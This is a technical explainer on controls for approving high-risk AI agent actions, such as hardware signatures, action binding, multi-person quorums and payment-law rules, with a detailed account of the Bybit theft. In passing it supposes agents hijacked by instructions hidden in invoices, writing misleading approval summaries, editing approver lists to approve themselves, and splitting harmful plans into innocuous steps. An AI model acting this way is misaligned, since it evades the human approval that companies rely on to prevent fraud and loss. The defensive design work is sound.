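# Alternatives to hardware signatures for authorizing AI agent actions: threshold signatures, multi-party computation, HSMs, out-of-band approval and air-gapping

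## What it means to authorize an agent's action, and what a hardware signature does

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by calling tools, services and other programs. Companies connect agents to payment systems, code repositories and customer files, and most of what the agents do there is harmless or easy to reverse. A small share of their actions are high-consequence, meaning they could cause harm that is large or hard to undo, such as making a big payment, deleting a database or releasing new software to customers. Authorization determines whether such an action may go ahead.

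A hardware signature is one way to authorize an AI agent's action. A person touches a small personal device, the device produces a digital signature for the action, and the system carries out the action only after checking the signature. A company can instead ask more than one person to sign, split a signing key among several holders, keep the key in a guarded machine that signs according to set rules, ask for consent on a separate channel such as a phone, or take the signing computer off the network altogether. These methods differ in what an attacker has to obtain and in how much of people's time they take.

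### Agent, approver and enforcement point

Suppose an agent that handles a company's invoices prepares a request to pay a supplier $500,000, including the supplier's bank account and the invoice number. The company's rules require the finance director's consent before the payment goes out, so the finance director is the approver. The enforcement point is the service that can carry out the action and does so only with valid authorization. Here it is a payment service that holds the company's bank credentials.

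The protection depends on keeping the agent separate from the enforcement point. If the agent also holds the bank credentials, a faulty or hijacked agent can skip approval and pay directly. So can an agent restrained only by an instruction to ask first. When the credentials are out of the agent's reach, the reason it proposed a bad payment matters much less, because the request stops at the enforcement point whether the agent misread an invoice or followed instructions an attacker hid in one.

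### Authentication and authorization

Authentication establishes who someone is, while authorization determines whether an action may happen. People often treat a login as if it settled both. The trade publication Biometric Update describes a situation in which an employee has logged in properly and an agent acting for them attempts a riskier task. For example, a finance director might log in at nine, and an agent working in her session might try to pay $500,000 at three. Her login is genuine, but it contains no information about the payment.

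A fresh biometric check does not by itself show that a person agreed to a particular action. In *What proof of human presence must mean*, an October 2026 opinion piece, Gervais imagines an agent about to send a confidential customer file to an outside adviser. The system receives a successful match against an employee's enrolled fingerprint or face and labels the transfer "human-approved". The match establishes only that a sample resembled a template. Showing that the employee agreed to send this file to this recipient requires separate evidence.

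### Hashes and signatures

That evidence is usually a digital signature, which relies on a hash function. A hash function H turns a message of any length into a short, fixed-length string called a digest. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit digest. The same message always gives the same digest, changing one digit gives an unrelated digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two messages with the same digest. If m is the complete description of the payment in a standardized form, the action digest d = H(m) serves as its fingerprint.

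A signer has two mathematically linked keys. The private key, sk, stays secret, and the public key, pk, goes to anyone who needs to check signatures. The signer uses the private key and the digest to compute the signature, σ = Sign(sk, d). Anyone with the public key can then run Verify(pk, d, σ), which returns yes or no. Without sk, nobody can feasibly produce a σ that passes, and a σ made for one digest fails for every other. If an attacker changes the supplier's account number after the finance director has signed, the payment's digest changes and her signature fails the check.

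The public key also needs protection against replacement, although it is safe for others to copy it. If an attacker can replace the director's public key at the enforcement point with one of their own, they can approve any action they like, and every check will pass.

### A hardware signature, step by step

Many people keep private keys as ordinary files on a laptop, where any program running under the owner's account can read them, including an agent. A hardware device holds the key instead, so there is no file to read. According to *Laptops all have built-in security tokens these days* (2026), the private key can never leave the device, so a computer can only send in data to be signed, and the device signs after a physical action such as a press on a flashing button. USB security keys work this way, and so do the protected chips in current laptops and phones. For the $500,000 payment, the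 sequence is as follows.

1. Once, in advance, the finance director's device creates a key pair. The private key stays inside, and the enforcement point stores the public key next to her name.
2. The agent submits the payment. The enforcement point computes the action digest and sends a signing request to the director's computer.
3. The computer displays the payment. She reads it and touches the device, which may also ask for a PIN or a fingerprint.
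4. The device signs and returns the signature. The agent never handles the private key.
5. The enforcement point verifies the signature with the stored public key, confirms that it belongs to the pending payment, and pays. If either check fails, no money moves.

The main standard for these devices is WebAuthn, a specification for logging in. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) completed its third version, *Web Authentication* (2026), on 25 August 2026. The server sends a challenge, normally a fresh string of random bytes, and the device signs both the challenge and the website's address, so that a fake site cannot pass the signature on to the real one.

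According to Yubico's *Signing Extension Preview*, the device signs authenticatorData ‖ SHA-256(clientData), a block of information from the device joined to a hash of information from the browser, so the signature covers more than the server's data. A company can still use this for payments by including the action digest in the challenge. Its own enforcement point can then check the signature, but a bank or an auditor whose software expects an ordinary signature over the payment itself cannot.

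### YubiKey 5.8: what has shipped and what is a preview

Yubico, the maker of the YubiKey security key, addressed this limitation in its 5.8 firmware, which became generally available on 21 July 2026. Yubico (2026) presented the release as a move from authentication to authorization and listed approving agents' actions among its uses. Yubico's *Beyond the login* gives the example of requiring a touch of the key before an automated workflow alters the structure of a production database.

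An extension named previewSign signs exactly the bytes it receives. The owner touches the YubiKey once to set up a signing credential. A server can then derive any number of public keys from the public part of that credential, without the device. To get a signature, the client software hashes the message and sends the digest to the YubiKey, together with a "ticket" that identifies the derived key. The owner must touch the YubiKey again for each signature. The YubiKey then recreates the matching private key, signs the digest, and discards the key. Anyone with the derived public key can verify the signature with standard software.

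Yubico uses derived keys for privacy, since two services cannot tell that their keys came from the same device. This privacy matters more for digital identity wallets than for a company's payments, where the company wants to know exactly which approver signed.

None of this is ready for a payment system yet. Yubico warns developers "Do not use this in production" and expects the algorithm and its identifier to change. Yubico's *5.8 Firmware Specifics* describes the extension as a preview, which the company has proposed for the fourth version of WebAuthn. *Passkey Signing* (Delitz, 2026) reported in September that no stable browser supports the extension, so developers have to use Yubico's own software kits.

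Support for version 2.3 of CTAP, the protocol between a computer and a security key, has shipped in finished form. It includes a marker that lets a payment credential work on other companies' websites. But Yubico's *YubiKey 5.8 Early Access* noted in February 2026 that payment confirmation in browsers did not yet work with plug-in keys. The same page directs anyone who needs production signing now to the YubiKey's older smart-card function. The models with US government (FIPS) certification stay on firmware 5.7.4 and lack the new features. A company that wanted hardware-signed payments in autumn 2026 would therefore build them on ordinary WebAuthn or on the smart-card function.

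### Merging code that an agent wrote

Software teams have had a version of this check for years. An agent writes a change for the main branch, the copy of the code from which the company builds its product. GitHub, which hosts the code, can act as the enforcement point. Under the rule described in GitHub's *About required commit signing*, contributors can push a commit (a recorded change) to a branch only if it carries a verified signature. A developer can keep the signing key in a Mac's protected chip with an app such as Secretive and require a fingerprint for each use. The agent can then prepare a commit under the developer's name, but it can't sign the commit without the developer's fingerprint.

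However, GitHub's "verified" label means only that a key known to GitHub made the signature, and many of those keys don't belong to a person. GitHub turned on commit signing for all bots by default in 2019 (Hutchings, 2019). It also signs the commits that people make in its web interface and marks them as verified, according to GitHub's *About commit signature verification*. CurrentStack's *Signed Commits for Copilot Cloud Agent* (2026), a secondary source, reports that GitHub's own coding agent now signs every commit it creates. An agent can therefore, without any human involvement, make commits that satisfy a rule requiring signatures.

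For a signature to represent a person's approval, the enforcement point must accept only keys known to be held in named approvers' touch-protected devices. Device settings also matter. In Secretive, the fingerprint check is optional, and the app can keep one approval open for a period during which it signs silently. Exemptions can also defeat these protections. According to GitHub's documentation on required signing, administrators can push unsigned commits unless someone extends the rule to them.

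### What the touch proves

W3C distinguishes several things that a product might treat as "human approval". A test of user presence is a simple interaction, typically a touch, that shows whether someone is at the device. User verification adds a PIN or biometric check and is meant to distinguish one user from another, but it does not tell the server who the user is, and two people who know the same PIN look like the same user. User consent means that the user agrees to the request, which W3C defines as including reading and understanding the prompt.

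No device checks whether the signer has read the payment details. A finance director who compared the account number with the contract and one who tapped out of habit during a phone call produce equally valid signatures. Many security keys also have no screen, so the director relies on her computer to display the payment correctly, and malware can make it display a different one. Gervais accepts that even a well-designed process cannot prove understanding or freedom from coercion. It can provide evidence that the expected person deliberately confirmed defined terms. That is much more than a login provides, but a company may still want more for a payment of this size.

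### Five questions for every mechanism

Alternatives are worth considering because a hardware signature leaves gaps. Asking the same questions about each method makes them easier to compare. The questions are listed below, with answers for one finance director and one security key.

1. *What must an attacker control?* A thief needs the key and, if the company requires it, the PIN. Malware on the director's computer needs only to wait for her touch and substitute another payment. A dishonest director needs nothing further, because nobody gives a second opinion. Control of the enforcement point is enough as well, and that holds for every mechanism.

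2. *Does the approval fit one action only?* It does if the device signs the digest of this payment together with a number that the enforcement point accepts once. If the touch merely opens a session, the agent can use it for anything the session allows.

3. *Does a person decide?* Someone has to be at the device, provided that nobody has configured the key to sign without a touch. How carefully that person decided remains unknown.

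4. *What delay and effort does it cost?* The touch takes a second. Checking a $500,000 invoice takes minutes, and the director may be on a plane. Volume is the harder problem. In *Every Bash Command Triggered Touch ID* (2026), a user of the coding agent Claude Code recounts how a configuration mistake produced a fingerprint prompt for every command the agent ran, dozens in a typical session. A busy agent might take 2,000 actions a day. At an assumed ten seconds each, approving them would fill about five and a half hours, and the approver would probably stop reading long before the end.

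5. *What happens when a key or a person is missing?* A key that cannot leave its device has no backup. If the director loses it, the company deletes her public key from the enforcement point, which is quick, but the payment waits unless she registered a spare beforehand or a colleague may approve in her place. WebAuthn also permits credentials that synchronize across a person's devices. These survive a loss, at the price of having the private key in more than one place. A spare key has a similar cost, since a thief can steal that one instead.

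## Tying an approval to one exact action and showing it truthfully

Every authorization method produces evidence that someone approved something. That evidence is useful only if the enforcement point can tell exactly which action it covers and the approver saw that same action before approving it. Well-understood cryptography provides action binding, which makes an approval valid for only one exact action. Showing the approver the true action is harder, and a failure to do so cost the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit about $1.5 billion in February 2025.

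### Binding an approval, step by step

When the agent requests the $500,000 supplier payment, the enforcement point turns the request into a record with fixed fields. The account numbers below are invented.

| Field | Content | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Service | Live payment service | Stops reuse of the approval at another service |
| Action | Pay a supplier | Separates a payment from, say, a change of bank details |
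| From | Company's main account | Stops a switch to another account |
| Payee and account | Supplier's name, account ending 4417 | Stops redirection of the money |
| Amount | 500000.00 USD | Stops an increase |
| Invoice | Number, and a hash of the invoice file | Fixes the document behind the payment |
| One-time number, n | Long random number | Stops a second payment on one approval |
| Expiry, t | 15:30 UTC today | Limits how long the approval lasts |

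The payment then goes through these steps.

1. The enforcement point writes the fields in a standard form, m, which includes n and t.
2. It computes the action digest, d = H(m), and stores m.
3. The finance director sees the fields on a display and approves. Her device returns the signature σ = Sign(sk, d).
4. When the payment is due, the enforcement point takes the record it is about to carry out, m′, and computes a fresh digest, d′ = H(m′).
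5. It pays only if Verify(pk, d′, σ) returns yes, n is unused, and the time is earlier than t. Otherwise it refuses.

The standard form matters because a hash function works on characters, not their meaning. If one program writes the amount as "500000" and another as "500,000.00", the digests differ, and the formatting alone would void a valid approval. It is more dangerous for two different payments to produce the same text. If a program joins the amount to the account number, a payment of 50 to account 1234 and a payment of 501 to account 234 both become "501234", and one signature covers both. A good standard form labels every field, fixes the order and the number format, and rejects records with missing or unknown fields.

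If an attacker changes the account ending 4417 to one ending 9082 after the director has signed, d′ differs from d and the payment stops at step 5. Sending the old digest with the new record does not help, because the enforcement point computes its own digest and ignores any it receives. The agent can submit the new account as a new request, but the director has to decide again.

The digest protects only what is in the record. If the record contained the supplier's name but no account number, the attacker could change the account without affecting the digest. The enforcement point must also build its instruction to the bank from the same record it hashed. If it checks one copy and pays from another, an attacker can alter the second copy. Gervais recommends testing for such gaps by taking a valid approval, changing the destination, permissions or file, and confirming that the system rejects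 each altered request.

### The enforcement point as the only route

Keeping the bank credentials in the enforcement point and away from the agent closes one way around the signature check. No other program or person should hold credentials that allow the same action. Companies tend to accumulate other ways around the check. An old script may contain the bank password, or the agent's browser may have a saved login for the bank's website. A database administrator who requires approval for deletions may forget that the cloud provider's control panel can delete the whole server.

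An agent that can edit the payment service's code, list of approvers or clock can approve its own payments or revive expired ones without any credentials. To check the arrangement, a company can list every credential the bank would accept and find out who or what can use each one.

### Replay, expiry and changes in the world

A replay is the reuse of a genuine approval. Without the one-time number n, an attacker who copied the director's signature could submit the same payment ten times, and the digest would match each time. The enforcement point has to mark n as used in the same database operation that releases the payment. If it checks first and marks later, two copies that arrive together may both pass. If the connection to the bank drops partway through, the service should check with the bank whether the payment went through before trying again.

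An expiry limits how long an unused approval stays valid. Tsipursky, in *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, imagines an employee who approves an agent's purchase of replacement machinery. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet with a larger quantity and a different shipping address. Binding the approval to the original order handles this case, because the changed order needs a new approval. Tsipursky also argues for a time limit, such as five minutes for a narrowly defined action, so that the permission does not stay valid all afternoon.

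Binding an approval to a request doesn't help when the request stays the same but the circumstances change. An approver might agree at ten o'clock to delete an unused database, and another team might start storing orders in it at noon. At one o'clock, the deletion request still has the same digest, so the approval still applies. An approval to send "customers.csv" to an adviser also covers whatever the file contains when the agent sends it, unless the approval record includes a hash of the contents.

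The remedy is to record the relevant facts as conditions and have the enforcement point recheck them just before it acts. For the supplier payment, the conditions might be that the invoice is still unpaid and that nobody has changed the supplier's details since the approval. For the deletion, the condition might be that no program has used the database for 30 days. No list of conditions will cover every change, which is a reason to keep the expiry short. But a five-minute expiry won't work if the finance director approves payments in the morning and the bank releases them in the evening, so the company has to choose a period for each kind of action.

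### What the approver sees

Blind signing means signing data whose meaning the signer cannot read on a trustworthy display. A security key without a screen always involves some blind signing, because the director has to rely on her computer's display.

An agent's own summary is a poor basis for approval, because a hijacked agent can write "routine payment to existing supplier" above any account number. Gervais proposes that the approval screen take its critical details from the same structured record that the enforcement point will use. The agent could add its reasons, but it could not alter those details without triggering a new decision. Tsipursky says the screen should show the target system, the recipient, the exact change, the records or money affected and the consequences. He contrasts this with a button labeled "Continue with agent action".

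These rules determine what the display should contain. They don't guarantee that the software which draws the display is honest.

### The Bybit theft

Bybit kept a large amount of ether (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) in a cold wallet, a store that is normally disconnected from the internet. The wallet was a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain, and it used software from the company Safe. It carried out a transaction only if at least three of Bybit's authorized signers had signed it. The signers reviewed transactions on Safe's web page and signed them with hardware wallets, small devices that hold cryptocurrency keys.

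The attack began at Safe, where attackers broke into a developer's laptop on 4 February 2025, according to preliminary findings reported in The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025). The developer had downloaded a software project that posed as a stock-investment simulator. The attackers took over the developer's active Amazon cloud sessions, which let them bypass multi-factor login, and timed their activity to match the developer's working hours. Safe's website carried their malicious code from 19 to 21 February.

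The security firm Sygnia investigated for Bybit. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) reports that Sygnia found the altered code on every machine Bybit's signers had used for the transaction, and that their browsers had loaded it from Safe's cloud storage. The code activated only for Bybit's wallet and one other address, which probably belonged to the attackers. In its interim report, Sygnia said it had found no break-in at Bybit itself.

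On 21 February the signers set out to move ether from the cold wallet to one that Bybit used for daily business. The code swapped the transaction's details just before it went to the hardware wallet for signing. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reconstructs the change from the code.

| Field | Ordinary transfer | What the signers signed |
|---|---|---|
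| Destination | Another Bybit wallet | A contract written by the attackers |
| Ether to send | The amount of the transfer | 0 |
| Data | Empty | A call to a function named "transfer" |
| Operation | 0, an ordinary call | 1, a "delegatecall" |

A delegatecall makes a wallet run another contract's code as if it were the wallet's own, so that code can change the wallet's stored settings. One of those settings was the address of the program that contained the wallet's rules, including the rule about signatures. The attackers' function was named "transfer", but it only replaced that address with the address of a program they controlled. The attackers' rules then applied to the wallet, and they emptied it.

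After each signature, the code put the original details back on the page and kept the signature for the altered transaction. Rivas and colleagues infer that the later signers also saw the transfer they expected. Two minutes after the malicious transaction went through, the attackers replaced their code on Safe's site with clean copies.

The loss included 401,347 ether. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* puts the total at $1.46 billion. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) rounds it to $1.5 billion and attributes the theft to the North Korean government.

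What the hardware wallets displayed is less certain. Rivas and colleagues show how the two transactions would look on a device that can display the separate fields. The differences are visible but are mostly in long strings of letters and digits. A device without that ability would have required blind signing. An investigator at the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis told Communications of the ACM that the signers approved without verifying the full details on the device. Even if so, a careful signer would have needed to know what "operation: 1" meant. Bybit had also made a legitimate delegatecall on 14 January, so that field alone would not necessarily have looked suspicious.

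### Where Bybit's design failed

Two of the five questions asked of a single security key help to show what failed here. One is what an attacker must control. Although the rule required three signers, control of one web page was enough, because every signer relied on it, and one developer's laptop gave access to that page. Another is whether a person decides. At least three people did, but they meant to approve a transfer and instead signed a change of control.

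Each signature was valid for the malicious transaction and would have failed for the transfer shown on the screen, so the approvals were tied to one exact action, but the wrong one. Tying them to a single action also gave limited protection, because this one handed over everything in the wallet. Decoding the data by hand is slow and takes expertise that few people would apply to a routine transfer. No key or person was missing, so the theft is not evidence of how the design handles such a loss.

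The attackers also submitted the signed transaction themselves. Rivas and colleagues point out that the wallet accepted a transaction from any sender if it carried the necessary signatures, and that anyone could obtain those signatures through Safe's public interface. They suggest an internal service that checks each transaction against predefined policies. Such a service would have stopped the theft only if the wallet refused transactions from every other source.

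According to Check Point Research's *The Bybit Incident When Research Meets Reality*, the firm had already reported attackers manipulating transactions through the same Safe function the previous July.

### What would have caught it

**Independent decoding.** Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* recommends that signers run a verification script on a separate, secure workstation and compare its hash, byte by byte, with the one on the hardware wallet. At Bybit, the script would have computed the hash of the expected transfer and the device would have displayed the hash of the altered transaction, so the two would not have matched. The method works only if the script doesn't come from the party that supplies the web page, and if people compare the whole hash. A 256-bit hash has 64 hexadecimal characters, and people often compare only the first four and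 last four. An attacker who can vary an unimportant field needs about 16⁸, or 4.3 billion, attempts to match those eight, which a fast computer can make within minutes.

**Readable displays.** Ethereum's EIP-712 standard lets users sign labeled fields instead of arbitrary bytes, so a device can display "amount" and "recipient". Because a hardware wallet draws its own screen, this can protect the signer even when an attacker controls the laptop. However, Rivas and colleagues note that EIP-712 does not make nested operations readable. A Safe transaction can contain an instruction to another contract, and the device displays that instruction as raw data unless its software can decode it. They argue that a simpler contract that could only transfer funds would have served Bybit better. Every message would then have been readable, and a delegatecall would have been impossible.

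**Simulation of effects.** A program can run the proposed transaction on a copy of the blockchain and report the results. For Bybit, it would have reported that no ether left the wallet and that the wallet's controlling program changed, which would alarm even someone who can't read the transaction data. The simulation has to use the exact data that the device will sign and run on a machine the attackers can't reach, because the altered web page could have simulated the original transfer instead. The results may still be wrong if conditions change before execution or a malicious contract behaves differently in a test. Ordinary business actions are harder to simulate. A company can test a database change on a copy, but it has no way to test what a recipient will do with a confidential file.

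Automated checks on servers help with narrower problems. After the theft, Safe added a check that a signature matches the transaction submitted with it, which would have rejected the mismatched details the attackers sent. But attackers who control the page can pass this check by submitting the altered transaction in full while still showing the original on the screen. Bybit also had its own AI system for spotting suspicious withdrawals, but a security researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM explains that a transaction can look normal to such a system when attackers gain access by deception.

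Safe said that verifying what a transaction will do is difficult across the industry, according to The Hacker News. For a company with an AI agent, the lesson is to avoid relying on one supplier for both the approval page and the means of checking it. A finance director could read the payment on her computer, then confirm the amount and account on a second device that runs separately maintained software.

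### The precedent in payment law

European banks have had to tie approvals to specific payments for years. The second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) requires strong customer authentication for many electronic payments, meaning proof of identity from at least two independent factors, such as a PIN and a phone. Article 5 of the accompanying regulation also requires dynamic linking. The bank must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, the authentication code must be specific to both, and any change to either must invalidate the code. The bank must also protect the integrity of what it shows the payer, from the creation of the code to its use. An approval page altered by an outsider, like the one Bybit's signers used, would not meet that requirement.

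The regulation doesn't prescribe a technique. *Definition of payee for dynamic linking*, an answer from the European Banking Authority (EBA), covers devices whose keypads have no letters and so can't accept a full international bank account number (IBAN). It allows the code to include part of the IBAN, or none of it, if the result meets Article 5. According to another EBA answer, the bank doesn't have to compute the code on the payer's device. A company that builds its own enforcement point has no reason to accept a partial account number, since hashing the full one takes no extra work.

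Dynamic linking also covers batches, which matter for an agent that prepares hundreds of payments at once. The payer can approve a whole batch with one code, specific to the total amount and the payees. The Central Bank of Malta asked whether the code had to be specific to every account number in a file that might contain thousands. The EBA's *Dynamic Linking for batch payments* confirms that it does, and that changing, adding or deleting any account number must invalidate the code. This wording leaves a gap, because swapping the amounts for two suppliers in the batch changes neither the total nor the payees. A digest of the full list, with each amount next to its account, closes the gap.

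The EU is replacing PSD2 with a new directive and a Payment Services Regulation. The Council of the EU adopted its position on both texts on 29 October 2026, according to Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026). According to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026), the European Parliament's economic committee has since approved the package, and the full Parliament is provisionally due to vote on 14 December 2026. Most of the new rules would apply only from late 2028 or 2029, so dynamic linking under PSD2 will continue to apply until then.

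### Secure Payment Confirmation

W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026), a web standard in development, directly addresses how payment details are displayed to the user. A company can already put an action digest into the challenge of an ordinary WebAuthn request, but the standard gives three objections to doing this with payment details: the challenge exists to stop replays, each bank would have to invent its own format, and nothing makes the browser display the details to the user.

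Under Secure Payment Confirmation, the website passes the payee, amount and payment instrument to the browser. The browser displays them in its own window, and the user's device signs them in a standard format along with the challenge. Code on the web page, including malicious code inserted into a trusted site, cannot bypass that window or alter the signed details, a protection that Bybit's signers lacked.

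The bank still has to compare the signed details with the payment it expects. W3C gives the example of a merchant that tells the bank the price is $100 but tells the browser it is $1. The customer approves $1 and the signature is genuine, so the bank discovers the fraud only if it checks the signed amount against its own record. An enforcement point must make the same check when an agent supplies the details for the browser to display.

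The standard protects against a dishonest web page, but someone who controls the browser or the operating system can still falsify the window. It also includes a mode for automated testing in which the browser simulates the user's acceptance of the payment screen, so a company shouldn't let an agent control the browser in which its director approves payments. Its fields describe only purchases, not other agent actions such as deleting a database or releasing a file.

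Secure Payment Confirmation is also unfinished. It became a Candidate Recommendation, a late stage in the W3C process, in June 2023 (W3C, 2023). The version of 2 July 2026 is still a draft at that stage, and W3C requires two independent implementations that work together before the specification can advance.

### An accurate display of a harmful action

Even if all of this works, the finance director can still approve a fraudulent payment. Suppose a fraudster uses the supplier's hacked email account to send an invoice with a new account number. The director reads the supplier's name, the account number and the amount on a trustworthy screen. They match the invoice, so she approves, and the enforcement point pays exactly what she approved. A week later, the real supplier asks for its money.

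The display was accurate throughout, but the harm depended on who owned the account, which an account number doesn't show. Banks can supply some of that information. The Paypers reports that since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer a check of the payee's name against the account on euro transfers. A fraudster who opens an account under a nearly identical company name may still pass the check.

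The same problem is harder to solve for software releases. An approval can bind a release to the hash of its exact code, and the screen can list every changed line, but the approver can still read those lines and miss a subtle security flaw. An agent can also split a harmful plan into steps, each harmless on its own and accurately described.

The approver needs knowledge that the record doesn't contain. The director might get it by calling the supplier on a number from an old contract. A second approver might already have it, such as a purchasing manager who knows the supplier has used the same bank for ten years.

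## Requiring several people to sign separately

A t-of-n quorum requires at least t of n named parties to approve an action. In its simplest form, each approver signs the action with their own key, and the enforcement point counts the signatures. For example, a purchasing manager who knows a supplier's usual bank can stop a fraudulent $500,000 payment only if it needs her approval as well as the finance director's.

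Suppose the company names the finance director, the purchasing manager and the head of accounting as approvers for large payments and requires any two of them to sign each one. This is called a 2-of-3 quorum.

1. The enforcement point sends the same payment record, with its action digest d, to all three approvers.
2. Each approver who agrees signs with their own device, so approver i returns σᵢ = Sign(skᵢ, d).
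3. The enforcement point runs Verify(pkᵢ, d, σᵢ) with the public key it has stored for that approver.
4. It counts the people with a valid signature, each person once, and pays when the count reaches two. The one-time number and the expiry apply as before.

An attacker who steals the finance director's key can now produce only one of the two required signatures. In *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, Fernandez (2026) proves that an attacker with fewer keys than the rule requires cannot pass the check, as long as nobody can forge a signature. In an experiment in the same paper, the software rejected all 2,000 attempts to satisfy a two-signature rule with one key, which confirms that the program counts signatures correctly. Fernandez does not analyze how hard it is to steal the second key.

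The method needs no new cryptography, and the approvers' devices don't have to communicate with each other. However, whoever checks the approval must be able to handle several signatures. The company's own enforcement point can do this, but a bank that expects one signature per payment can't.

### The two-person rule, separation of duties and multi-signature contracts

The idea is much older than digital signatures. Under the two-person rule, nobody can take certain actions alone, however senior they are. The best-known example is the release of nuclear weapons. The US standards agency NIST includes the rule in its catalog of security controls as "dual authorization". According to myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, which reproduces NIST's text, the rule is meant to reduce the risk from insiders. NIST also tells organizations to consider the danger of waiting for a second person when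 public safety requires an immediate response.

Separation of duties is the broader principle of dividing a job among people so that nobody controls all of it. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* gives the example of not letting the staff who administer access controls also administer audits. A quorum depends on this kind of division. If the finance director can edit the list of approvers, she can add an invented colleague, register a second security key in that name, and sign twice.

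Blockchains brought the two-person rule into software as multi-signature contracts, which store a list of addresses and the number that must sign. The wallet that Bybit lost was one of these. The computers that run the blockchain enforce the rule, so the company doesn't have to trust its own server to count the signatures. But as Fernandez notes, such a contract checks wallet addresses, not people. One person who controls two of the addresses can satisfy a 2-of-3 rule alone.

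### The checks in EP-QUORUM

Schrock (2026), in *Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)*, lists all the checks for approving agents' actions. Each approver signs a record, called a context, with a WebAuthn device that also verifies the user. The context contains the action digest, the approver's identifier, the time of issue and a hash of the quorum policy. The policy lists the eligible approvers and their roles, and sets the number of approvals required. The enforcement point then makes these checks.

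| Check | What must hold | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | Every signature in the set is valid | Forged approvals |
| Action | Every context contains the digest of the pending action | Approvals borrowed from another action |
| Role | The policy lists each approver in the role they signed under | A real employee with no say over this action |
| Distinct humans | No approver appears twice, and none of them started the request | One person filling two places |
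| Distinct keys | No key appears twice | One device registered under two names |
| Threshold | The required number has signed | Partial approval |
| Order, where required | Approvers match the sequence in the policy, with increasing times | A final approval before the earlier ones |
| Window | All signatures fall within a set period of the first, 15 minutes by default | Slow collection of the missing approvals |

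The enforcement point refuses the action if any check fails, any entry is unreadable or any condition is unrecognized. It therefore refuses a set that contains two valid signatures and one invalid one. Someone could exploit this rule to block a payment by adding an invalid signature, so the service that collects approvals checks each signature before recording it. The enforcement point repeats all the checks because an attacker may control the collecting service.

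The enforcement point must also get the policy and the approvers' public keys from its own trusted source. An attacker who could submit a policy along with the signatures would submit one that requires only one approver.

Some commercial products let the person who made a request help approve it. Classmethod reports that the multi-party approval feature in Snowflake, a cloud data service, requires two approvals by default but lets the requester give one of them. If an agent files a request under an employee's account and that employee is an approver, only one independent person has to approve it. A company can turn self-approval off. It should also treat the employee an agent works for as the requester of anything the agent proposes.

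A software check for "distinct humans" compares identifiers and keys, so it can't tell whether one person registered two identities with two devices. Only the process for enrolling approvers can prevent that.

EP-QUORUM is an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards and has neither adopted nor endorsed it. The current draft, dated 6 September 2026, expires in March 2027. Schrock's company, EMILIA Protocol, publishes the reference software in three programming languages. The three versions give the same results on a shared set of test cases, but Schrock acknowledges that this isn't independent confirmation, because one team wrote them all. The draft is more useful as a checklist than as something to build on.

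### A flaw in the ordering scheme

The order of approvals can matter. The company might want the purchasing manager to confirm the supplier's account before the finance director decides whether to release the money.

Earlier versions of EP-QUORUM linked the contexts to prove the order of signing. The director's context contained a hash of the purchasing manager's context, which was meant to show that the manager had signed first. But a context is only the text to be signed. Anyone could prepare both contexts in advance, have the director sign hers in the morning and the manager sign his in the afternoon, and then present them in the required order with matching timestamps. Every check would pass, even though the director had approved before anyone confirmed the account.

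The September revision hashes the completed approval, including its signature. If S₁ is the manager's finished approval, the director's context must contain

link(S₁) = SHA-256(label ‖ 0 ‖ S₁),

where the label is a fixed text that names the scheme and 0 is a single zero byte. Nobody can compute this value before the manager has signed, so the director can't sign first. If someone later replaces the manager's signature, even with another valid one, the link changes and the director has to sign again.

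The repair proves that one approval depended on another. It doesn't prove that the director looked at the manager's approval, or when either person signed, since the timestamps are only claims. Nobody has formally proved the new construction. A company that doesn't need approvals in a particular order can count signatures instead.

### How much protection a second signature adds

Suppose an attacker has a probability p of controlling any given approver, through a stolen key, malware or a bribe, and that each approver is compromised independently of the others. The probability of controlling at least t of n approvers is the sum of C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ for k from t to n, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. For 2-of-3 this becomes 3p²(1 − p) + p³. With an illustrative p of 2%, the result is 0.001176 + 0.000008, or about 0.12%, which is about 17 times lower than the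 2% risk with a single approver.

It is optimistic to assume that an attacker must compromise each approver independently. Let c be the probability that a shared cause, such as one approval page that serves them all, gives the attacker every approver at once. The total risk is then c + (1 − c) × 0.00118. If c is 1%, the total is about 1.1%, more than nine times the risk without a shared cause.

The same formula gives the probability that enough approvers respond in time. If each has a 90% chance of answering before the deadline, a 2-of-3 quorum succeeds 97.2% of the time, because all three answer in 72.9% of cases and exactly two answer in 24.3%. A 3-of-3 quorum succeeds only 72.9% of the time, so more than a quarter of payments would miss the deadline. The table compares several rules. All the inputs are illustrative, not measured.

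| Rule | Attacker controls enough approvers | The same, with a 1% shared cause | Enough approvers answer in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 2% | 2.98% | 90% |
| 2-of-2 | 0.04% | 1.04% | 81% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.12% | 1.12% | 97.2% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.0008% | 1.00% | 72.9% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.008% | 1.01% | 99.1% |

When approvers can fail from a shared cause, requiring more signatures reduces the risk very little. Going from 2-of-3 to 3-of-3 lowers it from 1.12% to 1.00% and makes the process much less reliable. Halving the probability of the shared cause would lower the risk to about 0.6% without taking any of the approvers' time. A company with a working 2-of-3 rule should therefore look for what its approvers have in common before it adds a fourth approver.

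The shared weak point at Bybit was the web page, but it can also be an administrator. In February 2026, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, changed its multi-party approval service, in which approvers log in to a portal and vote (AWS, 2026). Before the change, an administrator of the login system could have reset the approvers' credentials and voted in their names. Approvers now also have to enter a six-digit code that AWS sends to their registered email address, which helps only if the administrator can't read their email. Personal signing keys avoid the credential-reset problem, but whoever maintains the list of public keys can still replace the keys on it.

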